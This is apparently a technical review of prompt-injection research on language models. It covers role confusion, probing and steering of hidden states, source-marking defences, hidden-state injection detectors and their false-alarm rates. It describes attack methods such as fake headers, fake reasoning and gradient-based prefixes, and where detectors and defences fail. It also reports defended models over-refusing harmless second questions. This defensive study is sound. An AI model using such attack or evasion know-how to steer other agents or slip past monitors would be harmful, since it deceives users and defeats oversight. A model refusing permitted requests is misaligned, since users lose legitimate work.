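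In 1,000 attempts, grouped by the average user score of the command's own tokens, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest.

The score did more than detect which templates mentioned the user. Ye and colleagues fitted a model that also takes the claimed role into account:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,C_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,C_{\text{tool}}$$

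Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the user score from 0 to 1. $C_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template names the user as the source and 0 otherwise, and $C_{\text{tool}}$ is defined the same way for a tool. If the template names the assistant as the source, the formula gives a success rate of 17% at a user score of 0.1 and 70% at 0.5.

They found a similar pattern when they put fake reasoning into user messages. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the reasoning score increased. Rewording the fake reasoning in ordinary language cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests the models did not evaluate the arguments.

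Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Ye explained why in a reply to Mogford, a security tester who repeated the experiments. The argument resembles an economist's use of an instrumental variable, which changes the supposed cause from outside. In the web page experiment, the template is the instrumental variable. The hidden states exist before the model responds, so the attack's success can't have caused the score. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to plain-text claims about the source, and affect whether the model obeys. Ye argues that anything with all three properties is either the model's representation of role or part of it.

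The argument requires the template to affect obedience only through the represented role. But a fake message header may also make the command stand out from the page, or signal that a new request starts there. Either effect could make the model more likely to follow the command without changing the represented role. Real user tags also signal a new request, so part of the disagreement is about how much the word "role" should include.

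### Why an accurate probe may not control behaviour

Changing the signal inside the model is a more direct test. Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states, and patching replaces all or part of a state with the corresponding values from another run. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching shows a causal contribution only under a particular setup, and that the result can vary with the prompts and the measure of behaviour.

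A probe's direction can predict behaviour well and still be useless for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the model obeys a command when the first is above 1. A claim that the user wrote the command raises the first number by 2 and the second by 0.2. From one text to another, the first number varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of only 0.02. One standard way to build a linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

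$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{user}} - \mu_{\text{tool}}) = \left(\frac{2}{4},\ \frac{0.2}{0.0004}\right) = (0.5,\ 500)$$

The probe relies almost entirely on the second number because it is the more reliable sign of the claim. The probe's score predicts obedience because the claim raises both numbers. But steering along $w$ barely changes the first number, so the model behaves as before. Steering along the plain difference, (2, 0.2), makes the model obey more often.

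Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to steer the model to follow the system instruction in four types of conflict. Without steering, it did so in 13% of usable answers. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, computed with the formula above, raised this only to 16%. When they instead trained another kind of probe on each type of conflict and steered along the average of the four directions, the figure rose to 53%.

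The researchers counted only usable answers because strong steering can ruin the output. At one setting, an automatic check scored the model as following the system instruction in 28% of cases, although 98% of all its answers were repetition loops. The successful direction also had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and source. It came from probes that predict which instruction the model will follow, so it shows that researchers can shift the decision, but not that the model bases the decision on the role tag.

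A change in behaviour may also have nothing to do with the source. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) steered the same Llama model as it answered a question about the capital of China. The system message asked for fewer than five words and the user asked for more than 30. Steering shortened the answer, as if it had strengthened the system instruction. But when Zeng swapped the two instructions, steering again shortened the answer, which was now what the user had asked for. Zeng concludes that the steering direction strengthens instruction following whatever the role. A tendency towards shorter answers would also explain both results.

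### A replication with a failed control

Mogford repeated the main experiments of Ye and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. He then asked whether the reasoning score reflects something the model acts on or only correlates with the real cause of its behavior.

He took 16 harmful requests with fake reasoning, in both the original and the reworded style, and steered the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction. When both styles had a reasoning score of about 0.93, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with the original style and 25% with the reworded one. The score appeared to make no difference to the success rate.

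A positive control then undermined this result. Mogford computed the difference between the model's states in successful and refused attacks. Steering along this direction should change the model's behaviour if steering works at all in this setup. Pushing refused attacks towards success changed the success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing successful attacks towards refusal changed it from 75% to 62%. With 16 prompts, these are changes of one and two attacks. Because this direction also failed, the failure of the reasoning direction is uninformative.

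Patching had a larger effect. Replacing the states of the original fake reasoning with those of the reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. He also enlarged the part of the difference that lay in the probe's role directions, but this did no better than an equally large random change.

This test could not distinguish a change of role from general damage, because many kinds of damage can stop an attack that depends on careful wording. Making a failing attack succeed is a stronger test, because a random change is less likely to do that.

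Mogford still leans towards seeing the score as a by-product, because about 95% of the difference between the two styles lay outside the probe's role directions and the score stopped predicting success among texts of the same style. Neither finding is strong evidence. The role directions occupied only four dimensions out of thousands, so if the 95% refers to squared length, the remaining 5% is far more than expected by chance. Texts in the same style may also have scores too similar to predict much.

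In the reply, Ye agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not its cause. The team's early steering results looked good but turned out not to be robust. They claim that role confusion causes prompt injection, not that changing the probe's direction would cause it. Ye also conceded that the fake-reasoning experiment is harder to interpret than the template experiment, because rewording changes many things at once.

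This position is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the probe only measures role, failing to steer the model with it doesn't count against the theory. To test the theory, someone has to find the role representation another way and change it.

### Steering with the difference between two claims

A later experiment did find a direction that controls whether gpt-oss-20b obeys an injected command. The researchers again used commands hidden in web pages. They put the same command after a plain-text header labeling it as either user text or tool text, then averaged the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11 for each version. They subtracted the tool average from the user average to get the steering direction.

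Adding this direction to the version with the tool header raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the version with the user header reduced success to nearly 0%. With about 50 trials per setting, a rate of 80% is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, which is far too little to explain the change. Random directions, tested with 20 trials per setting, did not have the same effect.

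This is better causal evidence than the correlation, because the input text stayed the same while the hidden states changed. It also avoids the main problem with Mogford's patching test, since it made failing attacks succeed. It doesn't contradict his results, because he studied fake reasoning in chat messages and used different directions.

But the direction came from claims in the text. Both versions of the command were inside a genuine tool output, so the experiment did not test whether the model uses real role tags. The direction also contains every other difference between the two headers' effects, including any signal that a new request has begun. Steering also raised the probe's user score to nearly 100%, but that doesn't show that role was the cause. In the two-number example, steering along the plain difference also raises the probe's score, although the model acts only on the other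 number.

Researchers could compute the steering vector from identical passages inside real user and tool tags, and test whether adding it still makes the attacks succeed. They could also remove the probe's directions from the vector before adding it. If attack success still rose but the user score did not change, the score would be a by-product of the steering rather than the reason the attacks succeed.

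### At which layers does a patch change the model's choice?

Yu and colleagues tested whether a direction that separates instructions from data also affects which tool a model chooses. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt called for a weather tool, such as a question about the weather in Reykjavik, and the other called for a calculator.

At the last token before the model answers, let $h$ be the state in the calculator prompt and $h^D$ the state in the weather prompt. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 that points from the average state for data to the average state for instructions, taken from separate prompts. The researchers replaced either the part of $h$ along $d$ or everything else:

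$$h_{\text{role}} = h + \big(d \cdot (h^D - h)\big)\,d, \qquad h_{\text{rest}} = h^D - \big(d \cdot (h^D - h)\big)\,d$$

If $h$ is (1, 2), $h^D$ is (5, 7) and $d$ is (1, 0), then the first patch gives (5, 2) and the second gives (1, 7). The share of pairs in which the model switched from the calculator to the weather tool was:

| Layer | Whole state replaced | Only the part along the role direction | Everything else |
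|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could distinguish instructions from data well before layer 18, and in an easier version of the task they did so perfectly from layer 4. Yu and colleagues therefore describe a gap between the layer where probes can read the role and the layer where changing it affects the model's choice.

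We can't conclude much about role in particular from the failure of the early patches, because replacing the whole state at layers 8 to 16 didn't change the choice either. The last token's state probably did not yet contain enough information about the tool, and later layers could still add that information from the unpatched words of the request.

The late patches are also hard to interpret as changes of role. Both prompts contained a genuine user instruction, so they differed in the tool they called for, not in role. Yet swapping only the part of the state along $d$ shifted the tools' scores more than four-fifths as much as replacing the whole state did. If $d$ represented only role, the swap would have changed almost nothing, so by these layers $d$ must also reflect the choice of tool.

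The likely reason, as noted earlier for the probe, is that the prompts used to derive $d$ call for different tasks, so the direction may partly represent the action the model is about to take. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate role. A cleaner test would patch between two prompts that contain the same command, presented as an instruction in one and as data in the other.

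They also ran an experiment closer to a real attack, using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with injected commands. They paired runs that had the same task and the same kind of tool output, but the model obeyed the injection in one and ignored it in the other. Copying the last token's state at layer 20 from an obeying run into a resisting run raised attack success to 65%. Control changes, such as a random direction or a patch at another position, gave 6–8%. The reverse swap lowered attack success in obeying runs to 15%. However, a whole state contains everything that differed between the runs, possibly including a decision the model had already made.

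### Editing states during an attack

Yu and colleagues also edited hidden states without copying them from another run. For each part of AgentDojo, they computed a direction $d$ from the average state in resisting runs to the average state in obeying runs. When a state went further along this direction than harmless prompts normally do, they pushed it back:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \max\big(0,\ h \cdot d - \mu\big)\,d$$

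Here $\mu$ is the average for harmless prompts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. In the larger tests $\lambda$ was 32, so the edit did much more than return the state to normal. It moved a state that was 1 above the average to 31 below it.

The effect depended on position. In 96 attacks on each model, editing the states at different tokens gave these success rates:

| Position of the edit | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
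|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84% | 83% |
| Last token before the action | 31% | 33% |
| The injected command | 28% | 30% |
| A random token | 83% | 82% |

Probes read the source role most accurately at the last token, but editing the injected command stopped slightly more attacks than editing the last token. Editing a random token is a weak control, because its state probably extends less far along $d$ and so the edit changes it less. The results could therefore partly reflect the size of the change, although the models still completed about 95% of harmless tasks.

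Attacks also succeeded more often in longer runs. With a single-token edit at layer 20 of Qwen, 23% of attacks succeeded in runs with one step and 39% in runs with three or more. With the edit at layer 24, the figures were 25% and 84%, so the later edit did almost nothing in the longer runs. The injected text stays in the prompt, and a model that calls several tools can draw on it again each time. Editing the states of the whole tool output at layer 24 reduced the overall attack success rate from 54% to 32%, and repeating the edit at layers 20 and 22 reduced it to 27%.

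Most directions worked only for the channel they came from. A direction from artificial tool outputs cut attack success on similar outputs from 85% to 15%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. Directions from those channels lowered success from 33% to 22% for Slack and from 62% to 19% for memory. This specificity is surprising if the model uses one general signal for source role, especially since the probe could still read the role after the researchers removed channel information.

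At layer 20, a state's position along the direction that separates instructions from data distinguished AgentDojo runs in which the model obeyed the attack from those in which it resisted, with an AUROC of 0.73. But editing along that direction at the same layer changed the success rate of 240 Slack attacks only from 34.6% to 33.8%, about the same as editing along a random direction. Editing along a direction derived from obeying and resisting Slack runs, rather than from the role of the text, lowered the success rate to 21.2%. So a direction that separates source roles well can help predict whether an attack succeeds even when editing along it barely changes the success rate.

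## Can a source signal be kept strong through the layers?

A role tag marks only the edges of a message, and only attention can pass that signal on to the tokens in between. But the software that assembles the prompt usually knows where each token came from, so it could mark every token directly. Researchers have tried shifting the tokens' position numbers, adding a vector for each source, and rotating the vectors of data tokens. Some methods mark the tokens once, at the input, while others repeat the mark at every layer, on the theory that a signal added only at the input fades with depth.

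### What models learn from ordinary tags

Training with ordinary tags can teach a model to respond to something other than the source. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to favour system instructions over conflicting user instructions, then tested it with a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. A model that tracked the source would obey this sentence in the system message but not in the user's message. The fine-tuned model refused about 99% of the time in both cases, so it had learned to resist the wording wherever it appeared. The training had made the model less sensitive to the source, since the original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system.

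They then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either an instruction or data. In one example, the system message asked the model to label questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical. If the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the model was supposed to reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, the model's answers barely changed, because it had learned to carry out certain kinds of task whichever role they came from. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 72% of hijacking attacks from the online game Tensor Trust, up from 33%.

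The retrained model still relied on position, and it reliably followed a system instruction only when the instruction was near the start of the text. In one test, adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Shifting the instruction's position numbers away from the start, without adding any text, also made the model gradually stop treating it as an instruction.

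As a remedy, Wang and colleagues left a gap of $d$ in the position numbers between the system text and the user text:

$$p_i = \begin{cases} i & \text{for system text} \\ i + d & \text{for user text} \end{cases}$$

The experiments used gaps of 256 and 512. With rotary encoding, the gap leaves attention within each message unchanged but makes the two messages look further apart at every layer. With the original training data, the gap raised resistance to Tensor Trust attacks that try to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2. Resistance to hijacking rose less, by 4 and 13 points. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by one or two points. The gap is still a position cue, but the software sets it and an attacker's text can't change it.

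Models can also learn to resist attacks in one channel but not in others. In *TRACER* (2026), a model trained against malicious follow-up messages obeyed 18% of attacks in that form, but 53% of the same attacks when they arrived as retrieved documents. Training a small Qwen model with varied channels cut the success rate of document attacks from 65.5% to 6.1%, while accuracy without attacks stayed at 78–82%.

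### Marking each token at the input

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a role vector to each token's own vector before the first layer:

$$x_i = e_i + s_{\text{role}(i)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's ordinary vector and $s$ is one of four role vectors, for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. If "delete" has the vector (3, 1) and the data role has (0, 2), then "delete" enters the network as (3, 3) when it appears in data. Fine-tuning trains the role vectors along with the model's other weights.

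Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, with no attacks. Attacks then succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 49% for a model that had only boundary tags. The hardest attack, which adds a fake reply to the user's request and then a new instruction, succeeded 60% of the time instead of 93%. When training included attacks, average success on unfamiliar variants fell from 17% to 10%. General helpfulness scores changed by at most about 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

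Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. Instructions keep their ordinary vectors, and data tokens enter as

$$x_i = R\,e_i, \qquad R(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, \dots) = (-a_2, a_1, -a_4, a_3, \dots)$$

The rotation turns the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The rotation has no parameters to learn, and it moves each token's vector by about 1.4 times its length. The size of an added role vector depends on training.

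Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 51,800 ordinary examples. All versions, including the unmodified one, had boundary tags and a prompt explaining which part was data. To measure separation, they inserted an extra instruction into either the instructions or the data. The score is the share of extra instructions that the model ignores in the data, out of those it follows in the instructions. Four of the models scored:

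| Model | Tags only | Added role vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Averaged over all six models, rotation lowered the success rate of attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of attacks hidden in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On the attacks that Wu and colleagues used, it lowered the average success rate from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the rate fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral and only from 43% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. Helpfulness scores stayed within about three points of the unmodified models. However, Mistral followed only 25% of legitimate extra instructions, down from 45%, so some of its resistance may come from ignoring extra instructions in general.

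Adding role vectors did little in the tests by Zverev and colleagues, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. Both groups tested Llama 2 13B on the same kinds of attack, but Zverev's group found that the role vector lowered the attack success rate only from 45% to 44%. Zverev's group used a different version of the training data and chose its training settings separately, so the benefit may depend on such details.

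Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, did find a benefit from role vectors, but also a cost in helpfulness. They suggest that giving every token in a message the same shift interferes with its meaning. Their method adds a second vector that depends on the text:

$$x_i = e_i + s_{\text{role}(i)} + \alpha\, c_i$$

Two extra attention steps compute $c_i$ before the first layer. In the first, each token can attend only to its own part of the prompt. In the second, information passes between the parts. The model learns the weight $\alpha$. After training Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions, they obtained these results:

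| Marking | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Attack using the weights | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 50.7% | 99.0% | 79.3% | 84.2 |
| Tags and role vector | 33.4% | 61.5% | 38.5% | 78.6 |
| Tags, role vector and context vector | 26.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 83.6 |

The context vector restored most of the lost helpfulness but barely helped against attackers who could use the model's weights. Without the role vector, it lowered average attack success only to 44.7%. An attacker can also partly influence $c_i$, because it depends on the text. The full method increased the number of parameters by 1.7% and response time by 3.9%.

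Ma and colleagues also tested fake tool results that claimed the user's task was complete and then gave a new instruction. These attacks succeeded 57% of the time with tags, 58% with the role vector and 45% with the paper's full method. Training on attacks reduced all three rates below 5%.

### Repeating the mark at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a mark given only at the input loses its effect as it passes through the layers. They therefore add a role vector at every layer $\ell$:

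$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + s^{(\ell)}_{\text{role}(i)}$$

Each layer learns its own vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005%.

They first trained three models on ordinary instructions and then on examples containing injected ones. In this second stage, the models either imitated correct answers or learned to prefer the correct answer to the one an attacker wanted. Handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time with any kind of mark, so they could not show which was best. The researchers also used a gradient-based attack, in which an attacker with the weights repeatedly adjusts a 100-token prefix to make the desired output more likely. Its success rates were:

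| Model and training | Tags | Role vector at input | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, imitation | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

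Kariyappa and Suh report that attack success was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with the next best method, but the smallest reduction in the table is 1.4 times, for Llama 3.1 with preference training. The attack ran for 200 steps against the preference-trained models and 50 against the others, so the two kinds of training are hard to compare. Helpfulness generally changed little but fell by 4.2% for Llama 3.1 with imitation training.

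Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small network at every layer except the first. It edits only the states of marked tokens:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g\, n(h)) \odot W_{\text{in}}\, n(h)\big)$$

Here $n(h)$ is the state rescaled to a standard size, the $W$s are learned matrices, SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The edit therefore depends on what the state already contains, unlike the fixed vectors of Kariyappa and Suh. Penman compared it with other methods trained on the same data, using Qwen3.5 9B:

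| Method | Separation | Legitimate extra instructions followed | Hijacking success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, no mark | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, special tokens around data | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Unchanged model, vector at every layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Unchanged model, small network at every layer | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

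The model with no mark scored almost as well on separation as the others, but it ignored over a third of the legitimate extra instructions. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. A high separation score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the source. The model with special tokens resisted hijacking better than the one with a vector at every layer, though its main disadvantage was that it became less useful. A signal given only at the input can therefore still have a strong effect deep in the network.

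The small networks also cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 12.8% to zero, and the model could still quote all 500 test passages exactly. A gradient-based attack on 50 items succeeded 72% of the time, but this fell to 14% after the networks were trained against such attacks.

A strong mark can damage information about the text it labels. In another experiment, Penman trained marks to make the model treat code as if it were in a different programming language. With fixed vectors, the model wrote in the chosen language 97% of the time but attempted the original program's task only 5% of the time. The vectors were about as long as the hidden states and damaged the information about what the program did. With small networks instead of fixed vectors, the model attempted the task 58% of the time.

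Marking every token with its source doesn't stop data from influencing the rest of the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that models without an enforced separation between instructions and data cannot prevent every prompt injection. This is partly because untrusted text passes through the same attention as instructions, and partly because finite training cannot cover every way of wording an attack. A source mark doesn't directly address either problem.

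### Does an input signal fade with depth?

The tag almost surely remains recoverable in exact arithmetic, so "fading" must mean something weaker than erasure. The signal could shrink relative to the rest of the state, become harder for a simple probe to read, or have less effect on what the model does.

The first of these is plausible because hidden states usually grow with depth. If a role vector of length 2 enters a state of length 10, it is 20% as long as the state. If later layers don't change the role vector but increase the state's length to 100, that falls to 2%. LayerNorm then shrinks the whole state, including the role vector, before the next layer uses it. Adding another vector of length 2 at that depth would help little, but a method with separate vectors for each layer can learn longer ones where the states are larger.

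None of these experiments measured the relative size of the role signal at each layer. The closest evidence comes from Kariyappa and Suh's work with Qwen, whose states were much larger than Llama's. Role vectors with the usual small starting values gave poor protection in Qwen, and starting values five times as large worked better. This suggests that relative size matters, but not that an input signal shrinks with depth.

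Zverev and colleagues measured how readable the source signal was by training a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell whether a token belonged to the instructions or the data. They used 517 prompts and replaced the data in half of their examples with a randomly chosen instruction, so that the probe could not identify data by its wording alone. In the unmodified model, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With rotation, its accuracy was 100% from the start and remained the highest. With an added role vector, its accuracy also started at 100% but later fell to about the level of the unmodified model.

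The added vector therefore became harder to read, while the rotation stayed easier to read. But instructions came before data in these prompts, so position may have helped the probes at every layer. Their accuracy on the unmodified model's later layers could reflect order as well as source.

They also looked for a direction at layer 15 that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the unmodified model, 39% of the tokens in injected instructions scored as instructions along this direction. In the rotated model, 15% did. However, the examples used to find the rotated model's direction contained rotated data, so that direction may partly reflect the rotation itself.

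Zverev and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the last token's state in the unmodified model and in each marked model. The similarity rose from near 0 to 0.8 at layer 8 and ended around 0.7 with rotation, and rose above 0.9 with the added vector. They conclude that the rotated model had not learned to undo the rotation. This comparison is harder to interpret because the models were trained separately and can differ for many reasons, and because it did not compare the two roles within one model.

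One experiment tested whether the model uses the mark by giving the tokens of injected instructions their ordinary vectors instead of rotated ones. Across 1,000 examples, attacks succeeded almost twice as often, although the text was identical. The mark at the input therefore affects behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show how its influence changes from layer to layer.

Kariyappa and Suh's attack results also concern whether the model uses the source signal. Repeating the mark across layers made it more effective, as expected if the signal fades. But their method also had about 33 times as many role parameters as the input-only version and could give each layer a different signal, so it might have worked better even if the original signal had not faded. They did not probe the hidden states or test a single mark placed halfway through the network.

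One set of paired runs could measure all three kinds of fading. Researchers would give a model the same prompt twice, marking a passage as instructions in one run and as data in the other. At each layer, they could measure how much the passage's state vectors differ between runs, relative to the vectors' length, and test whether a probe can distinguish them. They could also copy the passage's states at that layer from one run into the other and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Because the words and their order would be the same in both runs, neither style nor position could explain the result.

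## What does this imply for defences against prompt injection?

Some defences against prompt injection rely on a probe that reads the input's source from the hidden states, and others rely on the model itself acting on that information. A third kind works outside the model and needs neither. Being able to recover the input from the hidden states is of little use to a defender on its own, because the software that assembled the prompt already has every token and role tag. A compute-intensive search like SIPIT would only return information the software already has.

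### Detecting injections from hidden states

A detector can raise an alarm even if the model ignores the signal, so it needs only readability. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker. It takes the last token's hidden state once after the model has read the user's request $x$, and again after the model has also read an outside document $d$. It then subtracts one from the other:

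$$\Delta = h(x, d) - h(x)$$

A linear classifier predicts from $\Delta$ whether the document has added a task. If the user asks for a summary and the document contains only facts, the task stays the same. If the document also contains a request for a translation, the second state should reflect both tasks. The classifier doesn't have to identify the source of the new task, because the software has already identified the document as external.

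Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier only on harmless inserted tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on kinds of text that weren't in its training data, including malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). The AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents and several languages, the AUROC for one model was 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

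In one control, the harmless documents contained the same questions as the injected ones, but phrased as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering..."). For a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of document apart was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The deeper states therefore contain information that separates a request from a mention of the same question.

The signal also depends on how the model interprets its task. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked a model to summarise real chat logs, which are full of requests to a chatbot. A version of the detector that measures the distance between the two states gave these harmless logs a score of 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary documents and 1.57 for injected ones. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any requests in the log, the score fell to 0.54.

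TaskTracker's tests used single requests. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents that work through many steps. (This is not the Dong who proved rank collapse or the Dong who reconstructed long prompts.) They trained linear probes on the state just before the model starts its reply, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. In the strictest test, where the kind of task, the attack and the system prompt were all new to the probe, the AUROC was 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on the test itself.

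The probes also kept an AUROC above 0.95 when another language model rewrote the injections until they worked against the agent. But that search didn't select for injections that evaded the probes, and an attacker who knew about the probes would try to evade them too.

Ye and colleagues propose a different detector, which raises an alarm when the role a probe assigns to a text doesn't match the text's true tag. They did not test it, but Edelman and colleagues later caught injections this way with their role probes.

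A probe that always read the true tag would be useless for this purpose, because it would always match the software's label and never raise an alarm. The method may also flag harmless text, such as a page from a discussion forum, because ordinary user messages still had high user scores inside tool tags.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, of which 10 contain injections. A detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will catch 9 or 10 of the injections and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

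$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. The same detector looks much better on a test set with more attacks:

| Share of documents with injections | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and injected examples, and 20–25% of Dong and colleagues' test cases for one of their largest models were injections. AUROC doesn't change with the share of attacks, so a detector can score high and still have this problem. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless documents.

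How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 100 harmless documents could make an agent tiresome to use, but a brief extra check on each would do little harm. Dong and colleagues chose the second option. When their probe's score passes 0.5, the software inserts a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and repeats it for the next three turns.

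They tested this on attacks that had been especially successful. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | No defence | Reminder with every tool result | Inserted reasoning at every turn | Inserted reasoning after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
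| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

Inserting the reasoning at every turn stopped about as many attacks as inserting it only when the probe triggered it, so the probe mainly helped by preserving usefulness. For the two largest models in the table, a plain reminder with every tool result did about as well and needed no probe. Each completion rate comes from 291 runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

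The experiment also shows that a signal that probes can read may not protect a model until something makes the model act on it. Probes detected injections almost as well in two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so the signal doesn't come from safety training. Dong and colleagues found that models that had read an injection sometimes never mentioned the risk in their written reasoning, and sometimes noticed it but followed the injection anyway.

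### Defences that rely on the model

Role vectors or rotated tokens can clearly mark where input came from, but defences inside the model work only if the model uses that information. Training can instead teach a model to resist suspicious wording wherever it appears, as it did with GPT-3.5.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found such shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign, two published methods that fine-tune models on examples of injections. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted refusals:

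| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injected instructions often come late in the training examples, and the models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes second as suspect. Li and colleagues also found that adding one word common in attacks could raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while adding a neutral technical term did not. On topics missing from the defence's training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate even if it relies on the position and wording of text. The models are old, but training on any data with the same patterns would encourage the same shortcuts.

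Developers who can't retrain a model might use its existing role tags to put untrusted text inside a pretend tool result, but in one study this often made attacks more successful. In principle, the model should be less likely to obey the text, because OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested this with seven models acting as judges of other models' answers, while an automated attacker searched for text that would win a good verdict without a real answer. Of 60 comparisons with ordinary prompts, the tool wrapping made attacks more successful in 29 and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

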